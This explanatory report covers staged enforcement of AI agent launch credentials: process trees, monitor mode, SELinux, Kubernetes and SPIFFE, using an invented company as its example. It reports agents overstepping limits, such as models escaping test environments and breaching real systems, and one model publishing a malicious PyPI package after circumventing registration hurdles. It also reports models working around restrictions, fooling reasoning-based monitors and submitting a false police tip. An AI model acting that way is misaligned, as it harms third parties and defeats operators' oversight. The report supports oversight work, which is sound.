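# Staged enforcement of AI agent controls: from logging violations to denying launches and terminating process trees

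## How AI agents are started and where a control can check them

Staged enforcement introduces a security rule gradually into an organisation that is already operating. At first, the control only records the events it would have blocked. Once legitimate work complies with the rule, the control begins to block violations. The rule here is that every AI agent must run under a valid credential issued when it started. The last stage denies agents that lack one and kills the programs they have started. Security teams have long introduced controls on ordinary software in this order, and most of the evidence about staged enforcement comes from that experience. Agents are harder to control because one agent can start many other programs, including other agents, and because staff may start agents in ways that the security team has never listed.

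### From one launch to a tree of processes

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands, call tools and act over many steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls that software the harness; its coding agent, Claude Code, is a harness with a Claude model inside. The model can only return text, so the harness carries out each action the model chooses and hands back the result, and the model then chooses the next action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a one-sentence request to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again, starting several programs on the computer along the way.

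Operating systems track this work as processes. A process is a running program that can start other processes, called its children, which can start children of their own. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, according to Anthropic's reference for its tools. A child process normally gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are small named values such as a folder path or an access token. A token set before the agent starts can therefore reach every command the agent runs, as well as programs that nobody meant to authorise. Changes a child makes to its copy don't affect the parent, so a variable that one command sets is gone by the next.

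Tools may also be processes. For example, Claude Code starts a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server as a program on the user's machine. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI software to outside data and services.

Some of these programs keep running after the work they were started for has ended. Claude Code can run a long command, such as a development server, in the background while it does other work. If an ordinary command exceeds its time limit (two minutes by default), Claude Code usually moves it to the background instead of stopping it. Background commands started by the main conversation can keep running after the agent's final answer. In unattended sessions they get 30 minutes by default, or up to two hours if the model specifies a longer limit, while sessions in a local terminal have no limit. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes a similar feature in another vendor's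 agent and mentions servers and watchers that should run until someone stops them.

Agents can also start other agents. In Claude Code the usual form is a subagent, which works on a delegated task in its own separate context and returns only its result to the parent. A subagent stays inside the session that created it. Claude Code launches subagents without asking for permission and applies its permission rules to their tool calls instead. Other arrangements start a separate agent program. Docker's *Background agents* gives a configuration in which a coordinating agent sends one task to Claude Code and another to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and collects the results from both. Agents can also start other agents without anyone planning it in advance. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a model at OpenAI launched a nested Codex session to reach a command-line tool.

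A process tree is a running program and all the programs it started, directly or through others. To stop an agent, an operator has to stop the whole tree, because killing only the top program can leave a development server, an MCP server or a nested agent running.

### Five launch paths and one credential

A launch path is any distinct way to start an agent. People can start Claude Code from a terminal, a desktop app, code editor extensions, a website or Slack, and automated pipelines that build and test code can run it with no person present. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes another path, a software library that lets any Python or TypeScript program run the same agent loop. The library includes the Claude Code program, so most users don't need to install it separately. An analyst who adds the library to a notebook can therefore run an agent that an inventory of installed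 applications may well miss.

An invented company, Fennick, will serve as the example throughout. It starts 100,000 agents in a normal week.

| Launch path | What starts the agent | Launches per week |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler | Software that assigns jobs to the company's servers | 80,000 |
| Developer terminals | Engineers typing a command | 15,000 |
| Test pipeline | Automatic checks on each change to the code | 4,500 |
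| Notebooks | Analysts running code in interactive documents | 480 |
| Disaster-recovery job | A routine that rehearses restoring systems from backup | 20 |

The figures count only agents that a person or an ordinary program starts, not those that other agents start. The scheduler and the terminals account for 95% of launches. The disaster-recovery job accounts for one in 5,000, and Fennick could lose that job for weeks without noticing until it needed its backups.

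Fennick wants each of these agents to carry a launch credential, a token or identity that the agent receives when it starts and that later checks use to recognise it as authorised. The credential belongs to one run, unlike a password or an ordinary access key, which a person may use for years and in many programs at once.

OpenAI uses a central service called Control Room, announced in November 2026, that can stop jobs on its research systems. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), when a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room and requests an identifier, which ties the job to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run). The job then attaches the identifier to every request it makes for model output. Anthropic has a narrower control in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent whose code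 runs inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that each session gets a token with fewer powers than the user's own credentials, and that Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting those credentials.

Both designs need something to issue the credential at launch. At Fennick, that means changing five launch paths. The scheduler is a single piece of software managed by one team, but the terminals are on every engineer's laptop and the notebooks belong to whoever wrote them.

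### Three places to check

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) lists four places to install a control over what agents do: a gateway between the agent and its tools, the library developers use to build the agent, the operating system kernel, and the agent vendor's own product. It is a proposed specification, so it gives no evidence of how well any of them works in practice. It covers decisions about individual actions, such as whether the agent should send an email given what it has just read. Checking whether an agent is authorised to run at all is simpler, and a control can do it at three points: when a process starts, when the agent calls its model, and when it uses the network or a credential.

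When a process starts, a control in the operating system can check the program file, its arguments, the user account and the parent process. It can refuse the launch before the program has done anything, and because it runs on the same machine, it can also kill the process tree later. The tools for this are old and well tested. Anthropic's engineers write that agents may be a new kind of software, but they "still read files, open sockets, and spawn processes".

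Agents are hard to recognise. A short script that sends text to a model over the network and executes the replies looks much like any other script. An agent may also start a subagent without launching a new agent program that a control could check. Virtual machines hide even more. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why the monitoring software on their computers could not see inside its virtual machine. The isolation that contained the agent also kept the monitoring software out. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

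Model access is harder for an agent to do without, because it needs a model to choose its next step. Before the inference engine (the software that runs the model) answers a request, it checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. It rejects the request if the job has lost its authorisation or, in a fail-closed design, if Control Room is down. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI chose this point because research jobs run on scattered, constantly changing code, which is a poor place for a critical safeguard, while the inference layer has a small number of uniform code paths. One check there covers every research job that requests output from those engines, however the job was started.

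The check has limits, though. OpenAI says a model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop, because the engines cache recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. The job's own code also keeps running. It can continue to request output and be refused, and a server or file transfer that the agent started earlier would presumably continue. A check at the engine also can't stop a model that runs on another engine. OpenAI continually looks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Fennick would face the same gap if an analyst's notebook used a model from a provider that the company had never approved.

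The last of the three moments comes when the agent tries to reach something outside its own machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a check for git, the standard tool for sharing code. The agent holds only a limited credential. A proxy verifies that credential and inspects the request, for instance to confirm that the agent is sending code only to the branch its user configured, then attaches the real access token and forwards the request. This kind of check doesn't need to know which program made the request, but it misses anything the agent does entirely on its own machine.

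Checking only a request's destination is not enough. Claude Cowork's network filter originally allowed any traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Anthropic learned from an outside report that this also allowed uploads to accounts that did not belong to the user, and the proxy now passes only requests that carry the session's own token. Errico criticises existing network tools more broadly, arguing that firewalls guard the perimeter while agents work inside it with legitimate credentials, and that gateways verify identity without relating a request to what the agent did earlier. A launch credential does not resolve these problems, because it shows that someone authorised the run but not whether the agent is behaving well.

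Fennick should probably check agents at model access for broad coverage, and also at process start so that it can kill processes that are already running.

### Too strict too soon, or too lenient for too long

Suppose the scheduler and the terminals issue launch credentials and Fennick's other three paths do not yet. A strict control that went live today would refuse 5,000 legitimate launches in its first week, including every test run, notebook and disaster recovery rehearsal. Claude Code's command classifier blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands, by Anthropic's figures, and a user who meets such an error can often find another way to do the task. A missing credential, by contrast, blocks every launch on a path. Fennick could avoid this disruption by leaving the control in monitor mode, which records violations and lets them proceed, but an unauthorised agent could then also finish its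 task.

Events in 2026 gave operators reason to care about both errors. In July, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during internal security evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites a count by the nonprofit evaluator METR of about 700 agents involved. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

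These agents were running evaluations that the companies themselves had set up, so a rule about launch credentials would not have stopped them from starting. The incidents better illustrate the weakness of records that no one checks, which a legal commentary on Mondaq also criticizes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI says one of its teams observed some of the activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not recognize its significance. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April but surfaced only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past evaluation runs.

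Both companies also had stronger safeguards on other systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails on its production systems would have detected the incident as unsafe, and Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did. These are the companies' own judgements in hindsight. If they are right, the safeguards were effective but did not cover the evaluation runs. Fennick's notebooks are also not covered while only the scheduler and the terminals issue credentials.

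The staged sequence tries to avoid both errors through the order of its steps. Fennick first turns on the check in monitor mode and records every agent that starts or runs without a valid credential, so that it can find launch paths nobody had written down. The company then extends credential issuance one path at a time, until the disaster-recovery job gets its credentials as reliably as the scheduler does. It switches the control to enforce mode only after that. The control then denies any launch that lacks a valid credential and terminates the whole process tree of any agent already running without one. Linux can keep that tree together in a control group, or cgroup, so that it can be terminated as a unit.

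## Monitor mode: recording a violation and letting it proceed

A control in monitor mode applies its full rule to each event as it happens and records every event it would have refused, but lets them all proceed. Suppose an analyst at Fennick runs a notebook cell that starts an agent. The control checks for a launch credential, finds none, and logs a refusal, the same verdict as in enforce mode. The agent starts anyway, so the analyst notices nothing.

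Many companies already log the programs that start on their machines. Monitor mode differs from such a log because it records which launches the rule would have refused. With only the log, somebody at Fennick would have to work that out afterwards, which may be impossible if the log never captured the credential.

A dry run applies the rule to stored events. Fennick could write its rule today and try it on last month's launches, which takes little effort and catches badly written rules. But it can't reveal anything the old records left out. If no launch path issued credentials last month, every launch will fail the test and Fennick will learn very little.

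A warning notifies the person or program behind a violation, then lets the event proceed. Vendors often offer warnings as a version of monitor mode, but the message may change what people do next, and operators usually turn warnings on for that reason. A canary enforces the control on a small group, such as one team's laptops. Legitimate work in that group can fail, but operators learn how programs behave after a refusal, which they can't learn from monitor mode.

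### Three systems with a monitor mode

Monitor mode has been used longest with ordinary software. SELinux is a part of the Linux kernel that limits what each program may do. It labels every process with a domain, which identifies a kind of program such as a web server, and a policy lists what each domain may access. In enforcing mode, the kernel refuses any access the policy doesn't list. In permissive mode, it makes the same checks and logs what it would have refused, but allows it.

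An administrator can also make a single domain permissive while the rest of the machine stays in enforcing mode. According to Red Hat's *Permissive Domains*, from the manual for an old release of its Linux system, administrators writing a policy for a new application used to put the whole machine in permissive mode, which exposed every program on it. They then ran the application and used a tool called audit2allow to help turn the logged denials into rules. Fennick could likewise limit monitor mode to the launch paths that don't issue credentials yet.

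Under Content Security Policy, a website sends the browser a list of permitted sources for content such as scripts and images. The browser blocks anything from elsewhere, to stop attackers from slipping in scripts that steal what visitors type. If the site sends the list under the header `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`, the browser loads everything. For each item the list would have blocked, it sends a report to an address chosen by the site, with the page, the item's address and the rule it broke.

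A site can send both versions at once, enforcing an old, loose list while testing a stricter one, so visitors keep their existing protection. The reports come from real visitors, so they cover combinations of pages and devices that the site's owners could never reproduce. They also include a lot of noise, because browser extensions insert their own scripts and trigger reports about code unrelated to the site.

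Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, and Fennick's scheduler might well use it. Every request to create, change or delete something in the cluster passes through a central server, where admission policies can inspect it. An administrator writes a policy and attaches it to part of the cluster with a separate object, called a binding, which lists what happens to violations. `Deny` rejects the request. `Warn` lets it through and returns a warning to whoever made it. `Audit` records the violation in the server's audit log and, on its own, also lets the request through. The same policy can have one binding that denies violations in one part of the cluster and another that only audits them elsewhere.

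*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a sample policy for agents that help run a cluster. The policy applies only to requests made under the agents' own accounts. It forbids the agents to delete running workloads, scale them down to zero, or change the parts of the cluster that hold its control software or the agents themselves. The policy's binding lists both `Deny` and `Audit`, so it blocks violations from the first day. An administrator could put it into monitor mode by deleting `Deny` from the binding, without changing the rules. The paper proposes a framework and reports no measurements of how well it works.

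`Warn` prints an extra line in the terminal, which an engineer may ignore. When an agent makes the request, however, its harness will often pass that line to the model with the rest of the output, and Podala Narasimha notes that anything a tool returns can influence which tool the agent uses next. A warning could therefore alter the behaviour Fennick is trying to observe, so silent auditing is probably the better choice for a first survey.

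### A vendor's advice for agents

Keeper, a security company, sells a product that controls whether agents may run on a customer's computers. According to Keeper's *Agentic AI Policy*, a new policy starts in Monitor by default, and customers should leave it there while they check that it matches the right agents, before enforcing it. The next setting, Monitor & Notify, adds a message to users. In its sample policy, Keeper uses this message to tell users that the policy is only monitoring for now and to list what it may require later, such as a written justification.

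The stages come in this order partly because the product can't always tell whether a process is an agent. It recognises known agents by their process name, publisher, file hash or network traffic. It scores any other process from 0 to 100 on how closely it behaves like an agent, and the customer chooses the score at which a policy applies. The sample policy covers processes that score 90 or more on one group of machines. If ordinary build scripts score 95, an administrator will see that in the log before the policy interrupts anyone's build. The violation log is less help with a real agent that scores 60, because the policy doesn't apply to it.

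This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Keeper gives no figures to show that customers who monitored first had fewer interruptions. Keeper's check also differs from Fennick's because it identifies the software, the user and the machine, so an approved coding agent on an approved laptop passes without a credential for that particular run. The argument for monitoring first still applies to Fennick's, because both controls can refuse legitimate work when their information about it is incomplete.

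### What a record should contain

A monitor-mode log is useful only if readers can tell from each record what happened and whom to ask about it. SELinux is a good model. Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* shows a record of the Apache web server trying to look up a file's attributes. The record has two linked messages. One gives the verdict, "denied", and names the program, the file and the security labels on both. The other gives the outcome, the program's full path, the IDs of the process and its parent, and several user IDs.

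One of those user IDs, 48, belongs to the account the web server runs under. Another, 502, identifies the person whose login led to the process, and Linux passes it on to every process started from that login. Fennick needs both for its agents. If 40 analysts share one notebook server and all their agents run under its account, the account name won't identify the right analyst.

A log needs separate fields for the policy's verdict and the outcome of the access. SELinux records these in two messages. The first reads "denied" whether SELinux enforces its policy or the domain is permissive. The second contains `success=no` when the policy is enforced and `success=yes` when the domain is permissive. A reader who sees only the first message will think that SELinux blocked the access in both cases.

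The table shows a record that Fennick's control might write for the analyst's notebook.

| Field | Value in this record |
|---|---|
| Time and machine | Tuesday 14:06, analysis server 12 |
| Launch path | Notebook |
| Program | Python, with an agent library loaded |
| Parent process | Notebook server, process 8120 |
| User | Runs as the shared notebook account; analyst 212 logged in |
| Credential state | Missing |
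| Policy version | 7, monitor mode |
| Verdict | Refuse |
| Outcome | Started |

Notebooks don't issue credentials yet, so a missing credential on this path most likely has an innocent explanation. Someone can ask analyst 212, who confirms that the agent is theirs. Fennick then files the record with the other notebook launches. These launches will keep producing violations until notebooks issue credentials, and no one needs to investigate them individually.

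A change in one field can change what the record means. If the parent process were an agent with a valid credential, the record would show one agent starting another, and Fennick would have to decide whether the new agent should have its own credential. If the credential were valid but belonged to a different run, someone might have copied it, or a nested agent might simply have inherited its parent's token. The credential field should therefore distinguish between missing, expired, revoked and borrowed credentials instead of recording only yes or no.

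The launch path is the hardest field to fill. The operating system records which process started which, but it does not label a launch as coming from a "notebook" or a "test pipeline", so the control must infer the path from the chain of parent processes. Where that fails, the field should read "unknown". Those records deserve attention first, because they may come from a launch path that nobody has listed.

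The policy version matters because a change doesn't reach every machine at once. Keeper estimates a new policy takes up to about 30 minutes to arrive unless someone refreshes it by hand. In that time, two of Fennick's laptops could produce different verdicts on identical launches, and without a version number the log would look inconsistent.

None of these fields contains the agent's own explanation of what it was doing. An explanation can help an investigator, but it is a poor basis for a verdict, because facts such as whether a credential exists don't depend on how the agent describes its situation. Anthropic tested several monitors on transcripts from the incidents it disclosed in July. In one incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Monitors that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed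 this, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

### Why the log doesn't fully predict enforcement

Even if Fennick monitors for a month and fixes all 20 kinds of violation it finds among legitimate launches, enforce mode may still cause false denials. In the SELinux mailing-list thread *Switching to enforcing mode introduces new policy issues* (2015), Gaurav Gangwar advises Aaron Spector to also check the kernel's own messages, since a few denials appear only there, and to compare the two modes on the same build of the system.

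One reason for surprises is that the log may be incomplete. In permissive mode, SELinux logs the first instance of a denial and then suppresses repeats for a time, so that a busy program doesn't flood the log. The log can then show that a kind of violation occurs but not how often. If Fennick's control did the same, 4,500 launches from the test pipeline and 20 from the disaster-recovery job could leave one line each. An engineer who repeats an experiment might also see no new record and wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

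Policy authors deliberately suppress some other records. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that programs often probe for more access than they need, so logging each harmless refusal would fill the log. According to the Fedora Project, which develops a free Linux system, these expected refusals usually just make the program take a different code path, though suppressing them occasionally hides a real failure. Administrators can turn the suppression off, and a monitoring period seems a sensible time to do so.

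Even a complete log wouldn't show what a program does after being refused, because a refusal changes its behavior. A bug report on Red Hat Bugzilla quotes SELinux documentation on this point. Under enforcement, a program that can't read a directory may stop, leaving a single denial. In permissive mode, the program goes on to read the files inside, and each read can produce another denial. The person who filed the report disputed the documentation's claim that permissive mode reports only the first denial, but agreed that the program keeps running.

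The log can therefore overstate the number of problems to fix, since 40 records may all come from one missing permission. It can also miss problems, because many programs have fallback code that runs only after a failure, perhaps to retry the request, contact a different server or clean up temporary files. Monitor mode never triggers that code, so any violations or bugs in it stay hidden until the first refusal. At Fennick, a scheduler that retries each failed job five times would produce six refusals where the log showed one violation.

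An engineer can read the fallback code in ordinary software, but an agent's response to refusal depends on what the model produces at that moment. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on unintended actions by Claude. Most were forms of what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude found a way to get data that required a token or a fee, and others in which it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

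The PyPI incident is a longer example. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It found no free phone service, so it tried several ways to get money to pay for a number. When those failed, it found an email provider that didn't require one. If the first email registration had succeeded, the transcript would contain none of these attempts.

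Something similar could happen with launch credentials. When an agent at Fennick can't start a nested agent, it might do the work itself, call the model from a short script, or use another credential it finds on the machine. A monitor-mode log can't show which of these it would do, because the nested agent always starts. To find out, Fennick would have to refuse some launches, either on test machines or in a canary group.

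### What can go wrong in the meantime

The most obvious risk of monitor mode is that it lets the violation happen. If an unauthorised agent copies Fennick's customer records during the monitoring period, Fennick will have a detailed account of how the agent started but will not have prevented the copying.

The volume of violations makes this worse. Fennick's three uncovered launch paths will produce 5,000 a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 417 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Fennick is unlikely to employ that many people to confirm that notebooks have no credentials, so people will stop reading the violations. If an unauthorised agent then adds three records, nobody will see them.

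Anthropic had a similar problem with reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty environments and left the decision to a person. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were accumulating faster than staff could fix them. Some reviewers also dismissed valid flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It reinstated each flagged environment only after a fix. Training environments differ greatly from agent launches, but they shared the weakness that a flag had no effect until a person acted on it.

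Operators use monitor mode to learn what legitimate work looks like, so a less obvious risk is that they will treat everything it logs as legitimate. In Red Hat's Apache example, a file in the web server's folder carried a label intended for Samba, a program for sharing files over a network. The right repair was probably to correct that file's label. From the same record, audit2allow would produce a rule that lets the web server look up the attributes of every file with the Samba label. Fennick would make the equivalent mistake if it approved all existing notebook agents because they were already in use, including one that has had far too much access to customer data for a year.

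Finally, staff may think the control is already protecting them. SELinux writes "denied" even when it allows the access, and a dashboard that lists a policy as active may give the same impression. Anthropic and its evaluation partner held a similar mistaken belief in the July incidents. Both thought the test machines had no internet access, and Anthropic had told the models so in their instructions, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company knew until Anthropic went back through the transcripts. Some operators never leave monitor mode, and the longer it lasts, the fewer people will remember that the control doesn't block anything.

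### From record to discovery

Anthropic's July disclosure also shows that a violation can be on record for months before anyone acts on it. Evidence of the earliest case, from April, had been available for about three months when Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The company identified all three cases by the next day.

A fourth incident, from January 2026, went unnoticed for longer than that, at least six months. The review of 141,006 runs missed it because the AI agent searching for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

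In a second case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder through a police website. Citing the police department's statement, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that the tip was dated 18 July 2026, that Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and that the police heard about it on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic's own report confirms that Claude wrongly submitted sensitive forms on real websites, which it lists as one of its four categories.

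Neither case tested monitor mode. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most evaluations it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is closer to plain logging because the verdict came later, if at all. A control that judged each event as it happened could have shortened the delay, and Anthropic believes that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the July incidents sooner. But the delay would have been just as long if nobody had read the verdicts.

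In the false tip case, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to a passage from Anthropic's report in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A monitor built from those instructions might well have recorded no violation. Monitor mode finds only what the rule would refuse, so an operator also has to review some of the events that passed.

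### Reducing the exposure

One way to reduce these risks is to keep monitor mode but have people respond quickly to the violations it records. The legal commentary on Mondaq includes questions for companies about who reviews their alerts, how often, and what triggers a review. Fennick can make its 5,000 weekly violations manageable by grouping them by launch path, program and parent process. Familiar combinations go into a weekly count, and a new one alerts an engineer at once. The engineer needs both the authority and the means to stop an agent. Grouping may miss an unauthorised agent started from a notebook, because it can look just like the authorised ones, so Fennick should also check a random sample of the familiar records.

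How quickly people need to respond depends on what an agent can do. In the four incidents Anthropic analysed, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an engineer who responded within an hour of the first warning signs could have stopped most of them early. But the malicious package was available on PyPI for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. For harm of that kind, an alert helps little unless the engineer stops the agent before it acts.

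The other answer is to refuse, from the first day, the few things that have no legitimate use. Anthropic now does this in its high-risk evaluations. When a classifier detects that a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Existing systems can combine this with monitoring. A Kubernetes administrator can deny one kind of request and only audit another, and a website can enforce its old list of allowed sources while it tests a new one.

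Fennick could use the credential field to decide which launches to block first. A missing credential is likely to be innocent as long as some launch paths don't issue them, and an expired one may belong to a job that ran longer than expected. But nobody has a good reason to start an agent with a revoked credential, so the company could refuse those launches immediately and keep monitoring the rest.

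The list should stay short, because a judgement that an action is "never legitimate" can be wrong. Podala Narasimha's seemingly safe ban on agents deleting workloads would break a clean-up agent whose job is to remove old test programs. The sample policy softens the refusal with an error message instructing the agent to propose the change for review, which gives it an approved way to continue. That might make workarounds less likely, although Podala Narasimha did not test it.

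## Issuance coverage: knowing that every launch path is included

Fennick can't refuse agents that lack credentials until its legitimate agents have them. Issuance coverage, the share of legitimate launches that receive a valid launch credential, measures how close the company is to that point. Fennick has to calculate it separately for each launch path. Measuring coverage is harder than issuing credentials, which is well-understood engineering, because the issuing system has no record of an agent that never requested a credential.

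### How a program gets a credential

Fennick could give each launch path a password to exchange for launch credentials, but any agent that found the password could do the same. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, avoids stored passwords by basing each program's credential on what the program is and where it runs. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs credentials and a small program on each machine that hands them out. The documentation calls this program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so "helper" is a less confusing name.

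An administrator first registers each kind of program. A registration entry pairs an identity with the properties a program must have to receive it. Fennick might register the identity "notebook agent" for anything that runs under the shared notebook account on an analysis server. Programs started through a launch path that has no entry don't receive credentials.

Next, each machine proves its identity, a step called node attestation. On Amazon's cloud, the helper sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued to that machine, and the server validates it with Amazon. Other machines can use a key held in a security chip or a single-use token. The server then sends the helper only the entries that apply to its machine.

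Workload attestation establishes what is being started. A program requests a credential from a helper over a local connection, without presenting any secret. The helper gets the program's process ID from the operating system kernel and uses it to look up other facts, such as the user account or the program's location on disk. If these match an entry, the helper returns the credential. If they don't, the SPIFFE standard specifies a "permission denied" error. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, notes that a rogue process therefore can't get the credential of another program on the same machine simply by asking for it.

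How well this works for agents depends on which properties the helper can check. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists checks for Unix accounts, Docker containers, Kubernetes and Slurm, a job scheduler common on research clusters. These should easily cover Fennick's scheduler and test pipeline. Developer terminals are harder because an engineer's coding agent runs under the same account as everything else the engineer runs. An entry that also checks the program's location can distinguish Claude Code from a text editor, but not a notebook that runs an agent from one that draws charts, since both run as Python.

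The software that receives the credential, such as a proxy or the inference engine, checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time. If the credential is a token, the software also checks that it was issued for this recipient. A program can also use the credential to get further access. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes how the program can use it to identify itself to the server that grants access tokens.

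SPIRE examines a program that is already running, so an agent can't have its own SPIRE credential when a control checks for one at process start. Either the launcher has to obtain a credential first and pass it on, or the control has to give each new agent a few seconds to get one.

### Expiry and renewal

SPIRE issues certificates and tokens, but only the certificates come with a private key. By default, a certificate lasts one hour and a token five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The helper normally renews a certificate halfway through its life and sends the new one over a connection the program keeps open. A program that uses tokens has to request new ones.

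Renewal can fail on long runs. Suppose a harness requests one token and stores it in an environment variable. Every program the agent starts gets a copy, and renewing the token doesn't update those copies. The agent's credential is valid at launch but has expired five minutes later, perhaps halfway through a test suite. Fennick should therefore measure coverage at later checks as well as at launch.

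Longer certificate lifetimes would make this less common and would help when the server is down. With one-hour certificates, programs already running can survive an outage of about 30 minutes. SPIRE lets operators guarantee a longer margin, but the minimum setting is 24 hours, which requires certificates that last at least 36 hours. Anyone who copied one could use it for up to 36 hours.

Withdrawing a credential early is less reliable than letting it expire. Under the standard, a program should stop using a certificate that SPIRE withdraws, but a rogue program can keep using it. For Fennick to end a run before the credential expires, the recipient needs its own list of revoked credentials.

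Companies already run SPIFFE at scale. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for agents, cites deployments at Uber, Stripe and Netflix. It acknowledges that for ordinary programs in Kubernetes clusters, SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than its own design, but counts SPIRE's need for dedicated servers as a drawback. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a more basic limit, which is that the operator has to know and control the infrastructure the agent runs on. Fennick's disaster-recovery job may well fail this condition, because it restores systems onto fresh machines where nobody has installed the helper.

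*AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block has put SPIFFE and two related standards into production for agents. Block's experience is evidence that the three standards work together, but a company can run such a system successfully and still have agents start outside it.

### A credential for each run

A launch credential has to identify a single run, but SPIRE was built to identify kinds of programs, so every notebook agent at Fennick could share the same SPIFFE identity. SPIFFE's *WIT SVID*, which specifies a newer type of token, allows two copies of a program on one machine to receive tokens with the same ID. Fennick would have to add an identifier for each run, as Control Room does for research jobs.

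*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, proposes issuing an identity for each run at dispatch, when a person or a scheduler starts the agent on a task. In its example, an agent reconciles a finance team's accounts every night. Someone has already approved a template that lists what this kind of task may use. When the scheduler triggers the task, an access engine compares the template with the authority of whoever started it and keeps only what both allow. The result is a ten-minute grant that names one external report, two ledgers, a support operation and one channel for the summary.

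A broker then issues a credential for that grant, which in effect reads "agent X, acting for principal H, to do task T", where the principal is the person or system with the authority. All this happens before any of the agent's own logic runs. The credential expires no later than the task, and renewing it can't add permissions or extend the task's maximum lifetime. Each new run of the same agent needs a new credential.

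This suits Fennick's purpose better than a SPIFFE identity alone, although Fennick could use both, with SPIRE identifying the scheduler and the broker identifying each run. Silverlock calls the model a reference architecture and notes that existing standards cover only some of its parts. He advises starting with one limited agent. The design depends on agents going through the dispatcher. An engineer who types a command in a terminal bypasses the dispatcher unless Fennick changes that command to call the broker first.

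### What child processes and nested agents receive

A test runner or compiler that an agent starts is part of the agent's run, so it can use the agent's credential or none. A Claude Code subagent stays within its parent's session and can also use the parent's credential. A nested agent that runs as a separate program should have its own credential. If it uses its parent's, the log will record the two runs as one, and Fennick can't revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's.

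SPIRE bases the identity it issues on the properties of the process that requests it, rather than passing credentials from parent to child. But a child usually runs under the same account as its parent, so if the registration entry checks only the account, both get the same identity. A nested agent gets a separate identity only if the entry checks a property that distinguishes it from its parent.

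An agent started by another agent should have no wider permissions than its parent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials with cryptographic limits that an agent can tighten but not loosen when it delegates work. With these credentials, if Fennick's coordinating agent may read customer records but not change them, no agent it starts can change them either. The survey also covers VERA, a system for agents shared by several coordinators. In VERA, revoking one coordinator's authorisation cuts off a shared agent only if no other coordinator still authorises it.

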